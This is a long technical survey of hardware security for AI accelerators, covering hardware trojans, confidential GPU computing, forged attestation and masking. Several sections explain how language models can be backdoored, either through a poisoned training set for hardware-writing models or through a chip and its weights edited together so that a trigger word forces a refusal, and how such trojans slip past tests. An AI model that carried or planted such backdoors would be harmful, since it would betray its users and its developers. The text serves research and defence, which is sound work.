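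A chip can detect glitches with the same chain of gates that attackers use as a sensor. If a signal passes through fewer gates than usual in one clock cycle, either the voltage has dropped or the cycle was too short, and the chip can discard the result and repeat the calculation. The detection threshold is hard to choose because an accelerator's own current changes sharply when thousands of multipliers start or stop at once, so a detector sensitive enough to catch weak glitches will also raise false alarms. Designers need to spread several detectors across the chip, because a single one may miss an electromagnetic pulse aimed at a distant part. None of them would detect Rowhammer, because the arithmetic still works correctly on the corrupted weights.

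## Can the chip be trusted as it was designed and made?

The attacks described so far work on chips that do what their designers intended. A hardware trojan, by contrast, is built into the chip, and a buyer has no practical way to rule one out in a finished accelerator.

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) describes a trojan by its two parts. The *trigger* is the condition that activates it, such as a particular value on a wire or a certain number of completed calculations. The *payload* is the harm it then does.

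A trigger rare enough to escape factory tests takes little circuitry to build. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, about a hundred simple gates are enough to recognise it, but a tester trying a billion random values per second would need almost 600 years on average to hit it.

### Who could put one in?

A trojan can come from a supplier of circuit blocks or from the foundry. It can also come from the software designers use to generate circuits automatically, because someone who alters the generator can add trojans to every circuit it produces. Language models that write hardware code are a new kind of generator. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) describes RTL-Breaker, an attack that poisons a model's training data. The poisoned model writes a trojan or a needlessly slow circuit when an engineer's request contains a trigger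 word, such as "robust".

The specialists who turn the finished design into a physical layout could also add a trojan, as could anyone who intercepts the files on their way to the foundry, and it often takes only one dishonest participant.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) shows that a foundry can sabotage a chip even without adding circuitry. Swapping two of an adder's inputs doesn't change the sum, but it does change which transistors wear out. One common type of transistor ages while its input is 0, and slows down as it ages. The attacker therefore connects the inputs that are most often 0 to the transistors where a delay matters most. The chip computes correctly when new, so it passes every test. After some years, results begin to arrive too late, as they do in the glitch attacks described earlier. In simulations of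 four years' use, accuracy fell by an average of 51% for convolutional networks and 14% for transformers.

### Why neural networks make trojans easier to hide

A cipher has one correct output for each input and key, so a single wrong output proves the chip is faulty. A neural network makes mistakes even on a perfect chip, and developers usually judge it by its accuracy on test examples. If a classifier is right 94% of the time, nobody is likely to investigate one error.

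The accuracy measurement is also imprecise. With 10,000 randomly chosen test images, an accuracy of 94% has a typical sampling error of √(0.94 × 0.06 / 10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points. A trojan that corrupted one answer in 1,000 would lower the accuracy by at most 0.1 points, less than half that error.

An attacker can also do the damage gradually. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* presents six trojans that slowly corrupt the weights of a small digit classifier on an FPGA. The lowest final accuracy was 15.2%. The trojans added at most 136 lookup tables (the small logic blocks that make up an FPGA circuit), or about 0.3%.

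### Swapping weights inside the accelerator

Manufacturers usually build an accelerator before the models it will run exist, so an attacker can't know in advance which weights to change. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023), in *Evil from Within*, solved this problem with a trojan that the attacker programs later. Their example is a car that recognises traffic signs:

1. Before manufacture, the attacker adds a small memory and some comparison logic to the unit that loads weights into the accelerator. The memory is empty, so the trojan does nothing yet.
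2. After the car is sold, the attacker extracts its network and calculates a *backdoor*, a few weight changes that make the network read a stop sign as "right of way" if the sign carries a certain pattern.
3. The attacker writes the new weights and their addresses into the trojan, perhaps in a workshop or through a software update.
4. Whenever the accelerator loads weights from one of these addresses, the trojan substitutes the new ones on their way into on-chip memory.

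The model in off-chip memory never changes, so checksums that detect flipped bits and tools that search a model for backdoors find nothing.

The trojan's memory is tiny, so the backdoor can change only a few weights. Warnecke and colleagues found that large changes to two or three weights were enough before quantisation, but were impractical once the weights were stored in 8 bits. Suppose a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, which 8 bits divide into steps of about 0.008. If one new weight were 10, the range would have to extend to 10 and the steps would grow to about 0.043. This would change the stored value of nearly every other weight, and the trojan would have to replace about 44,000 of them. The attack instead makes smaller changes to more weights.

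The researchers built the trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design running on an FPGA. They calculated the backdoor from 30 photographs of stop signs, without the original training data. The attack succeeded 78% of the time with 30 changed weights in the last layer and a pattern covering 6.25% of the image. The trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and added no clock cycles. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94%. Quantisation had already lowered it from 97.4% to 94.5%, so a small further loss would hardly have looked suspicious.

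The attacker needs access before manufacture and again to the finished car. Warnecke and colleagues consider this realistic for governments and large companies. They loaded the new weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, so they did not demonstrate the hidden programming channel that a chip with fixed circuits would need. The trojan identifies weights only by their position, so it would replace the wrong ones if they were sent to the chip in a different order.

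### From image classifiers to language models

Trojans have changed along with the networks they target. In 2018, Clements and Lao attacked convolutional networks whose weights were built permanently into the chip, so the attacker knew the model at manufacture. Altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer of a digit classifier made it give a chosen input a chosen label, without changing its predictions on the test data.

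The neurons in *spiking networks*, a later architecture, communicate in short pulses and use little power between them. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) describes a trojan that fits in the area of a single neuron. The attacker triggers it with an input calculated to make that neuron produce an unusual series of pulses. From then on the neuron fires constantly, even with no input, and its pulses disrupt the rest of the network.

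For language models, the attacker has to change a whole answer, which is harder than changing one label. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, divided the backdoor between the model and the chip, extending an attack on image classifiers called *HAMLOCK* (2025). Their attacker is a supplier who adapts a customer's model to a custom accelerator and can therefore alter both:

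1. At one layer, a small circuit compares up to eight pairs of activations. It might check, for example, whether the 12th is larger than the 700th. The attacker edits the weights so that all the comparisons come out as required when a trigger word is present, and very rarely otherwise.
2. When they do, the circuit overwrites a few activations in later layers with values higher than the model normally produces there.
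3. The attacker has edited the weights of those layers to respond to these values with a certain kind of answer, such as a refusal. The circuit intervenes at only one token, and the model writes the rest of the answer by itself.

Without careful selection and editing, the comparisons would make a poor trigger. If each were like an independent coin toss, all eight would give the required result by chance on average once every 256 tokens, or about twice in a 500-token answer.

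On an uncompromised chip, the edited model behaves normally because nothing supplies the unusual values, so inspecting the model alone misses the attack. The attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

Token-by-token generation also provided a new kind of trigger. The accelerator has a signal that distinguishes prefill from decode, and this signal is not available to the model. Amgain and colleagues used it to make a trojan that activates when the model generates the trigger word, but not when the word appears in the prompt. For example, a user might ask the model to recommend an AI assistant, and the attack would begin when the model named a particular company. Filtering prompts for suspicious words would not prevent this. In tests where the payload was a refusal, this version succeeded up to 99.9% of the time.

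### FINN-Tro and the gap in generated accelerators

FINN is an open-source compiler that turns a quantised network into a circuit for an FPGA. The circuit is a *dataflow accelerator*, in which each layer has its own hardware and streams its output to the next layer. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) shows how someone who can alter the compiler could add a trojan to every accelerator it generates. This attacker needs neither the model nor its training data.

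FINN can simulate the design at several stages and compare its output with the original network's. But each check uses a single input and then resets the design. FINN-Tro evades these checks with a trigger that counts inputs. In the experiments the payload started at the fifth input, which a simulation that resets after every input never reaches.

The trojan is in the last layer, which calculates a score for each class. The accelerator then picks the class with the highest score. One payload adds 255 to the score of class 3, another swaps the scores of two classes, and another subtracts 255 from class 3. Each works either on every fifth input or on all inputs from the fifth onwards. The researchers tested all six combinations on an FPGA board, with one network that recognises handwritten digits and another that recognises objects:

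| Payload | When it acts | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Raise one score | Every fifth input | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Raise one score | Fifth input onwards | 10.12% | 10.00% |
| Swap two scores | Every fifth input | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two scores | Fifth input onwards | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Lower one score | Every fifth input | 91.43% | 83.29% |
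| Lower one score | Fifth input onwards | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Raising the score of class 3 makes the network choose it every time, which is right for about one image in ten. If the payload does this on every fifth input, the digit network's accuracy should be about 0.8 × 92.96% + 0.2 × 10.12% = 76.4%, close to the measured 76.2%. If it does this on every hundredth input, the same calculation gives a loss of accuracy of only 0.8 percentage points.

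The trojan increased the number of lookup tables by up to 6.7% in the digit accelerator and 2.5% in the larger object accelerator. Both increases are far larger than the 0.24% in Warnecke and colleagues' attack, but a buyer without a clean version of the accelerator would have no baseline to compare against. The accelerators ran at most 3.5% slower.

A trigger at the fifth input is easy to catch by testing a few images in a row without a reset. Ahmed and colleagues chose it for the demonstration and note that an attacker could use a higher number. At the object network's speed of about 2,000 images per second, a 32-bit counter could delay the payload by up to 25 days, longer than most tests. However, the count would restart whenever the device lost power, so a device that its owner switches off each night might never reach a very high number.

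### What each kind of check misses

A stricter functional test than measuring accuracy compares every output with that of the same quantised network running in software. The outputs should match exactly if the arithmetic uses integers. Floating-point outputs can differ because adding the same products in a different order changes the rounding, and these harmless differences can hide small malicious ones. The test can detect malicious changes only if an input activates the trigger.

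Engineers can also compare a chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be clean, often called a *golden chip*. This could reveal a dormant trojan, since even inactive circuits use some power. But power consumption normally varies between chips, and this variation can hide a small trojan. The infected FINN-Tro designs differed from the clean ones by at most 11 milliwatts out of about 2 watts, and 10 of the 12 used less power. More fundamentally, Warnecke and colleagues point out that no golden chip exists if the designer or a supplier inserted the trojan. The remaining option is to photograph a chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct its circuit. This is extremely expensive, and someone still has to recognise the malicious part of an unfamiliar design.

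*Redundancy* means running the same input on two chips and comparing the answers. It fails if both chips contain the same trojan, as two chips from the same production run probably would. Using chips from independent suppliers avoids this but at least doubles the hardware cost. Rechecking a random 1% of answers is cheaper and would expose FINN-Tro's most damaging payload after roughly a hundred inputs, but it would miss a single misread stop sign 99% of the time.

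*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a circuit has a certain property for every possible input, so a rare trigger can't hide a violation of that property. It is hard to decide what to prove and who should prove it. If the designer is dishonest, someone else with access to the design must produce the proof. In *proof-carrying hardware*, the supplier delivers a proof along with the circuit, but Warnecke and colleagues note that this is hard to scale to large designs. A proof that the adders add correctly would also miss Heidary and Joardar's attack, because the adders in that attack do add correctly.

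Another approach is to prove that each result is correct, whatever the chip contains. Suppose the accelerator multiplies a batch of inputs X by weights W and returns Y. A trusted processor can choose a secret list of random numbers, r, and check whether

Yr = X(Wr).

If Y is wrong and r comes from a large enough range, the two sides almost certainly differ. This method, called Freivalds' algorithm, takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. For the layer of 67 million weights described earlier and a batch of 256 inputs, the accelerator does about 17 billion multiplications. The trusted processor can calculate Wr once in advance, and each check then takes about 5 million multiplications, or 0.03% as many.

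This check would catch the swapped weights in the traffic-sign attack, because the trusted processor would use its own intact copy of W. It would miss Amgain and colleagues' trojan, which overwrites activations between two multiplications, unless the trusted processor also calculated the steps between them. The chip would have to send the trusted processor the results of every layer, which could take longer than the check. Rounding also makes floating-point results harder to compare. A proof that the results are correct cannot detect a trojan that leaks the weights without changing the results.

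### AI that inserts trojans and AI that looks for flaws

Language models have made it easier to write a trojan. *Unleashing GHOST* (2024) reported that trojans generated by language models consistently evaded one detection tool. In New York University's AI Hardware Attack Challenge, held over two years, teams used AI to add vulnerabilities to open-source chip designs and demonstrate working attacks. According to news of the study on the NYU Tandon researcher page *Hammond Pearce*, the best teams built tools that found a suitable place in a design and inserted the trojan with little human help. Two undergraduate teams with almost no experience of chip design produced flaws rated medium to high in severity. The targets were processors and cipher circuits, so the contest did not test whether AI could produce a trojan for a neural network accelerator.

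Under the rules in CSAW's *Applied Research Competition 2026* (2026), humans may not write any part of the trojan's design. Teams must also work out how the target circuit functions from the file that configures the FPGA, without the circuit's source code.

Detection has improved too. Knechtel and colleagues describe two tools, TrojanLoC and TrojanGYM. TrojanLoC uses a language model to read hardware code, and scored 99% on a measure that combines missed trojans and false alarms. TrojanGYM rewrites a trojan repeatedly until a detector misses it, and succeeds 83% of the time. The two figures do not conflict, because the detectors were different. But a high score on a fixed collection of trojans is weak evidence that a detector will catch trojans from an attacker who can test against it first.

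AI can also find accidental flaws before manufacture. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* applied a language-model workflow to NVDLA, NVIDIA's open accelerator design. The workflow listed what needed protection in one module, described possible threats, and wrote a test plan and simulation code. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator, including those that read and write memory. In the simulation, the module forwarded 30 of 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission. The other request went to an unused address.

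The flaw was a missing check rather than a trojan, and it was much easier to find than a trojan would be, because almost any request revealed it. It does not prove that any product is vulnerable, since a manufacturer may block unauthorised requests before they reach the module.

### Does verification keep up with new models?

A TPU runs many different networks, so its maker can verify one design and rely on the result for all of them. FINN generates a new circuit for each network, so each circuit needs its own check. Simulating many inputs without a reset would be a fairly easy way to narrow the gap that FINN-Tro exploits, but it would still miss Trojans triggered by long counters or rare input patterns.

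General-purpose chips are also becoming harder to verify. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) notes that compressing weights, quantising the KV cache and fusing several operations into one make an accelerator's control unit more complex. A new feature that adds ten independent on-off settings multiplies the number of combinations to check by 1,024.

*Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) found no standard way to verify the security of accelerators. Research had concentrated on GPUs, with little work on TPUs or on chips built specifically for language models, such as Groq's. Tests before manufacture work poorly on large designs and combinations of attacks, while tests on finished chips run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside. Most methods also look for known attacks, so they can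 miss a new kind of trojan.

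## Do memory encryption and isolation solve the problem?

Encryption can stop an attacker from reading, altering or replaying data outside a trustworthy chip, and on recent GPUs it slows language models by only a few percent. It does not hide how long the chip works, which addresses it uses or how much power it draws. NVIDIA's large data-centre GPUs appear to leave the weights unencrypted in their own memory. Researchers have also used equipment costing less than $1,000 to forge the proof that customers rely on to confirm that protection is on.

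### Reading, tampering and replay

If an accelerator keeps its weights and activations in ordinary DRAM, an attacker could chill the memory and read it in another machine, as in the cold-boot attacks described earlier. They could also tamper with the stored data, or *replay* it by recording a block and putting it back after the chip has overwritten it. Lee and colleagues describe the standard defence, *authenticated encryption*, which combines encryption with a hash and a counter.

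Encryption stops the attacker from reading the data. The simplest method would encrypt each 16-byte block separately with AES, but identical blocks would then look identical, so an attacker could see where data repeat. Accelerators mostly use *counter mode* instead. The chip encrypts the block's address together with a version number, which increases with each write to that address, to produce a string of random-looking bits called a pad. It then flips each data bit where the pad has a 1. To decrypt, it computes the same pad and flips the same bits back. The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the memory, so decryption adds little delay (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*).

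The version number ensures that the chip never uses the same pad twice. Suppose the chip used the pad 10110100 to encrypt 5 (00000101) and later 7 (00000111) at the same address. The memory would contain 10110001 and then 10110011. These differ only in the bit where 5 and 7 differ, so an attacker who compared them would learn which bit had changed without knowing the key.

Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. In counter mode, flipping a bit in memory flips the same bit of the decrypted value, so the flip that turned a weight of 0.5 into 32,768 also works on encrypted weights. The chip therefore also stores a *message authentication code* for each block of memory, a short hash that nobody can calculate without a secret key. When the chip reads the block back, it recalculates the hash and stops if it doesn't match the stored one. This would catch Rowhammer flips too, including triple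 flips that get past error correction.

*SeDA* (2025) points out that a hash alone doesn't stop replay, because the old data still match the old hash. If the version number is part of the hash, the old pair fails the check, but the chip then has to know the current version of every block. It can't simply keep the numbers in the same memory, because the attacker could replay those too. One solution for ordinary processors is an *integrity tree*, which contains hashes of the version numbers, hashes of those hashes and so on, up to a single value that stays on the chip. For 16 gigabytes of memory in 64-byte blocks, a tree in which each node covers eight others has ten levels, and one read may require checking several of them.

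### Why a fixed schedule made this cheap

An accelerator with a fixed schedule can compute the version numbers instead of storing them. If it writes each layer's output once per input, the output of layer 12 for the seventh input can have version number (7, 12). *GuardNN* (2020) used the layer number in this way. The weights don't change while the model is in service, so they can all share one version number.

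*MGX* (2020) generated every version number on the chip, so it needed no tree. It also let each hash cover more data. An 8-byte hash for every 64 bytes of data adds 12.5% to memory traffic, while one for every 512 bytes adds 1.6%. In tests based on an open-source Xilinx accelerator, MGX slowed inference and training by less than 1%.

Large blocks can add memory traffic, because the chip has to read a whole block to check its hash, even if it needs only part of the data. One layer might write its output in tiles of 1 by 3 values, and the next might read it in tiles of 2 by 2. A 2 by 2 tile in the corner overlaps two of the written tiles, so the chip reads six values to use four. *Seculator* (2022) calls GuardNN's 512-byte blocks impractical because each layer of a modern convolutional network may read its data in a different order. SecureLoop calculates the extra traffic for many combinations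 of blocks and tiles and picks the best. According to Lee and colleagues, this makes the same accelerator up to 33% faster.

Smaller blocks reduce the unnecessary reads but require more hashes. In an example from Xuan and colleagues, a layer writes 8 by 8 values and the next layer needs a 5 by 5 tile of them. With one hash for each 4 by 4 block, the tile overlaps all four blocks, so the chip reads 64 values to use 25. With 1 by 2 blocks, it reads only 30 values but also fetches 15 hashes.

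Xuan and colleagues published their own system, Seculor, in November 2026. Seculor analyses the whole network before running it and places block boundaries where tiles overlap. It was 50.2% faster on average than earlier secure designs and reduced traffic for hashes and other security data by 91.2%. These figures compare Seculor with other encrypted accelerators, so they do not show how much slower it is than an unprotected one.

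Some designs reduce traffic further by combining all of a layer's hashes into one with XOR. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) shows that this can create a weakness. Hashes of 5 and 9, for example, combine to 12 in either order, so an attacker who swaps the two blocks can pass the check. Including each block's position in its hash prevents this.

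### Do these savings carry over to language models?

Seculor requires every memory access to be known before the network starts, which is impossible for a chatbot whose answers vary in length. The version numbers should carry over to language models better than this placement of hashes.

The **KV cache** grows by an unpredictable amount, but it is fairly easy to protect. The chip writes each token's keys and values once and doesn't change them, so the conversation's number and the token's position can together serve as the version number. If a layer stores 4 kilobytes per token, an 8-byte hash for each token adds 0.2%. Quantising the cache from 16 bits to 4 would raise this to only 0.8%.

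**Paged memory** is harder. Serving programs such as vLLM scatter the cache over many small pages and reuse pages that are no longer needed. The same address therefore holds different users' data over time, in an order that no compiler can predict. The chip could store one version number per page. For 80 gigabytes of cache in 2-megabyte pages, this would take 40,000 numbers of 8 bytes each, or 320 kilobytes. With 64-kilobyte pages it would take 10 megabytes, a noticeable share of the 128 megabytes of on-chip memory in a TPU 8t. Lee and colleagues anticipated that accelerators might need more complex memory management as customers began to share them.

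In a mixture of experts, the chip reads different weights for each token, but the weights don't change, so neither do their version numbers. *MGX* had already found that a chip could work out version numbers for networks that are pruned as they run. However, the number of tokens each expert receives depends on the text, so a compiler can't match blocks to tiles in advance. Encryption hides an expert's weights but not their addresses, so an attacker who sees the addresses can infer which experts the router chose and, from that, much of the text.

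Large models also run on **many linked chips**, and data must be protected on every link. If each pair has its own key, 8 GPUs need 28 keys and 72 GPUs need 2,556. The keys take up little space, but encrypting the traffic can add a lot of overhead, especially in training.

### How many cipher engines would the memory need?

An AES circuit that encrypts one 16-byte block per clock cycle at 2 GHz can process 32 gigabytes per second. One circuit would be enough for a small edge accelerator with a memory bandwidth of 30 gigabytes per second. The HBM of a Blackwell GPU, NVIDIA's previous generation, delivers about 8 terabytes per second and would need about 250 circuits. Its successor, Rubin, reaches about 22 terabytes per second according to VentureBeat, and would need nearly 690.

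Lee and colleagues note that enough parallel engines can prevent a slowdown, but that they use significant chip area and energy. A chip with too few engines would be slowest during decode, when it already spends most of its time waiting for weights. With 125 engines instead of 250, a Blackwell GPU serving a small batch would generate tokens about half as fast.

Some lower-overhead schemes encrypt only the most important weights, or shuffle the rows and columns of the weight matrices. These can make a stolen model useless, but they don't protect users' data, and they don't help if the weights are already public. Other schemes detect tampering by using one bit of each weight as a *parity bit*, which records whether the number of 1s among the other bits is odd or even. The parity bit takes up an eighth of an 8-bit weight but a quarter of a 4-bit weight, so quantisation increases the overhead.

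### How a confidential GPU works

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with a trusted execution environment in its Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell. It has to work with a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, like the Intel server in the attack on PowerInfer. The process is described by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. It goes roughly like this:

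1. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and it blocks the host from its protected memory and most of its control registers.
2. The customer's virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. From this they derive separate keys for the different channels between them, 44 in all on an H100.
3. The GPU then proves its identity and condition, which is called *attestation*. It signs a report on its firmware and settings with a key that it derives from a secret fused into the chip at manufacture. The customer's software checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates and compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values. The host processor provides a similar report on the virtual machine.
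4. If both reports pass, the customer can release secrets, such as the key that decrypts the model.
5. The virtual machine encrypts data for the GPU and places them in a buffer in unprotected memory. The GPU copies them from there and decrypts them into its protected memory. Both ends count the messages, so a replayed message fails the check.
6. When the virtual machine shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

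Newer hardware can encrypt the link directly without this buffer, which should be faster, but the software has been slow to support it.

Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs applied the same principles to AI services in a 2025 paper on confidential inference. Prompts and weights stay encrypted until they reach an environment that has passed attestation, which protects both the user's data and the developer's model. If the accelerator has no confidential mode, a small trusted program on the host can decrypt the data and send it to the accelerator, but the accelerator and its link to the host then need some other protection.

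### Is the GPU's own memory encrypted?

The answer depends on the GPU, and for some models the sources disagree:

| GPU | Link to the host | Links between GPUs | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Unencrypted HBM |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, probably unencrypted |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | None in confidential mode | Encrypted DRAM outside the chip |
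| Rubin | Encrypted | Encrypted | HBM, unclear |

*CloakLM* (2026) reports that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to HBM but store the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting every access would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a Blackwell GPU, does encrypt its HBM, but its researchers could not test this because no cloud provider offered a B100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA (2025) says in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its external memory but does not say this about the B200, which makes *CloakLM*'s account more likely.

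NVIDIA advertises that Rubin's third-generation confidential computing covers a whole rack of 72 GPUs. StorageReview reports that the rack encrypts data in transit on every bus. Neither specifies whether the rack also encrypts data stored in HBM.

Leaving HBM unencrypted is reasonable if attackers can't access it. Gu and colleagues consider probing it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. But without encryption, only access control protects the weights. The Rowhammer attacks on page tables defeated access control on GPUs with GDDR6, although nobody has shown this on HBM or in confidential mode. Encrypting all memory with one key might not stop such an attack, because the chip would decrypt the data for any program that gained access through the corrupted page table.

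### What does it cost?

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same server, which had eight B200 GPUs, with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode slowed language models by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by as much as 30% to 40% with standard software.

Most of this difference came from how the host sends instructions to the GPU. Each time the host launches a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In a test that imitated one decode step with about 181 launches, confidential mode made the step take 2.4 times as long. Recording all the launches in advance and submitting them together reduced the extra time to 4%.

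Traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid. The slowdown was about 1.5% when serving a mixture-of-experts model on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. It was 10% to 13% when training on eight GPUs, because they have to exchange much more data.

The encrypted link to the host carried only about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single processor core did the encryption for each GPU. At that speed, a system that kept rarely used experts in the host's memory would need about 10 milliseconds to fetch 100 megabytes of weights. This could be a serious delay if it happened for many tokens.

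NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* gives a headline figure of 98% of normal performance in confidential mode, but the table of results for a B300 server shows a slightly larger slowdown. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, confidential mode reduced throughput by 3.9% on average and by 7.5% in the worst case. That slowdown is still modest for a hospital or a bank, but neither benchmark tested whether the protection works.

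### What stays exposed

Gu and colleagues examined the traffic between an H100 and its host and found that the GPU's control channel encrypts the content of commands but leaves much of their metadata readable. A malicious host could sometimes infer a command's type, and could reorder, repeat or drop commands. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so timing revealed something about their size. These leaks did not expose any prompts or weights. The researchers reported them to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the rest of the metadata and making the commands take constant time. They could not fully examine the software that launches users' programs, because NVIDIA has not published its source code.

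Confidential mode does prevent some of the attacks described earlier. The GPU is assigned to one virtual machine at a time and wipes its memory afterwards, so other customers can't read leftover data as they could in LeftoverLocals. It also disables the performance counters that Ding and colleagues used to measure how many tokens each expert received.

However, this isolation separates virtual machines, not the users of a single chatbot. If a service runs in one confidential virtual machine and shares its prefix cache among customers, they can detect each other's prompts from response times. Someone watching the network can still see the size and timing of encrypted packets.

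The machine's operator can observe even more. Jo and colleagues reconstructed text from an encrypted virtual machine by watching which pages of memory it used. An operator can also attach a power meter to the server or place an antenna near the GPU, and designs such as Seculor explicitly exclude power and electromagnetic attacks from their threat model. Confidential computing also cannot guarantee availability, because the operator can switch the machine off.

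### Forging the proof

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the host's memory bus. They built a probe that fits between a server's motherboard and its DDR5 memory, and recorded the traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

Researchers attacked Intel and AMD server processors that encrypted memory without using a changing version number, so the same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted block. By observing which blocks repeated while the processor was signing data, they could work out secret signing keys, including those that Intel processors use for attestation.

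Anyone with such a key can forge the processor's report in step 3. The researchers showed that a forged report also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, even though they did not break the GPU's own encryption. A dishonest operator could run a customer's AI workload without protection while the attestation checks still passed. The customer would then release the model's decryption key, and the operator could copy the weights and read the prompts.

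Version numbers would stop an attacker from comparing repeated blocks. But a general-purpose processor has no fixed schedule from which to calculate them, so it would have to store them for a very large memory and protect them with an integrity tree. Accelerators could avoid both because their work was predictable.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope. NVIDIA's position is less clear. Two months before TEE.fail, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against probes on the PCIe and DDR buses as a goal, but excluded "sophisticated physical attacks". A probe that costs less than $1,000 fits the description of a bus probe better than that of a sophisticated attack.

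The attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Most outsiders have neither, but a cloud operator has both, and confidential computing exists largely so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Customers who trust the operator's staff not to open the servers still gain protection from remote intruders and administrators. The GPU's unencrypted HBM may be harder to read than the host's encrypted memory, because an attacker can't easily insert a probe between the GPU and its HBM.

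### When the memory does the computing

All these designs decrypt the weights when they reach the chip and then do the arithmetic. In *in-memory computing*, the weights stay in an array of memory cells, and the array itself multiplies them by the inputs. In some analogue designs, each cell's electrical resistance represents a weight, the inputs arrive as voltages, and the currents from the cells add up to the result. Keeping the weights in place saves the energy of moving them, but it also removes the step between memory and arithmetic in which the chip could decrypt them.

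Many such arrays also keep their contents without power. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker can then read the weights after switching the chip off, without chilling the memory or hurrying. Even arrays that lose their contents without power keep the weights in the same place for a long time while running, which helps an attacker who can probe the chip with a needle.

One way around the problem is to make the key cancel out during the computation. Suppose every weight in a network is either +1 or −1. The chip multiplies all the weights in a row by a secret sign, k, before storing them. When an input x arrives for that row, the chip multiplies it by the same k. Each stored weight is kw, so the array calculates

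(kw)(kx) = k²wx = wx,

which is the correct product, because k² is always 1. The chip can use a secret sign for each column too, and correct the result as it leaves the array.

This needs very few secrets, only 20,480 signs for the 67 million weights in the 4,096 by 16,384 layer described earlier. But the encryption leaves patterns in the stored data. Where any two rows cross any two columns, each of the secret signs involved affects exactly two of the four weights, so the product of the four is the same before and after encryption. An attacker who reads the array therefore learns a great deal about how the weights relate to one another.

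Using a separate secret for every weight removes these patterns, but the secrets take up as much space as the model. Lee and colleagues describe a design that generates them with a cipher whenever the chip needs them. For this layer, the design would have to generate 67 million secret bits, and doing so would use some of the energy that in-memory computing is meant to save.

Another approach splits each weight into two numbers that reveal nothing separately. A weight of 5 might become 12, stored in the array, and −7, stored in a trusted processor. For an input of 3, the array calculates 36, the processor calculates −21, and the sum is 15, the same as 3 × 5. This hides the weights from anyone who reads the array, but it doubles the arithmetic because the trusted processor has to do as many multiplications as the array.

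A few designs instead exploit the small flaws that make every analogue chip different. The developer fine-tunes the model to one chip's flaws, so a thief who copies the weights to another chip gets a less accurate model. This makes theft less profitable but doesn't keep the weights secret, and the developer has to fine-tune the model again for every chip sold.

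## Can the leakage itself be removed, and at what cost?

Designers can remove much of the leakage, but the methods with the strongest guarantees still take too much time or energy for large models. Memory encryption leaves power use, timing and memory addresses visible, so designers have to make these signals independent of the secret data. One thorough method of making power use independent of the data multiplied an accelerator's energy consumption by 37.9. Computing on encrypted data hides a user's prompt from the server completely, but a GPU then needs more than a minute to process 128 tokens. Some models skip computations to reduce work, but hiding which ones were skipped usually requires the chip to perform them all, which removes the savings.

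### Splitting numbers into random shares

*Masking* splits each number into random *shares* that reveal nothing separately. Suppose a chip counts modulo 256, which means that 0 comes after 255, and has to add 5 and 7:

1. It picks a random number, say 200, as the first share of 5. The second share is 61, because 200 + 61 = 261, which is 5 modulo 256.
2. It splits 7 the same way, into 90 and 173.
3. It adds the first shares, which gives 290, or 34 modulo 256. Separately, it adds the second shares, which gives 234.
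4. The two results are shares of the answer: 34 + 234 = 268, which is 12 modulo 256.

The chip picks new random numbers every time, so the power used by either addition alone is unrelated to 5 and 7, and a correlation attack on just one addition fails. An attacker can combine measurements of both additions, but this takes many more traces because both measurements are noisy.

The chip can also multiply each share by a weight separately, much as in the split-weight design for in-memory computing described earlier. It can run a whole layer of multiplications and additions this way, once for each share.

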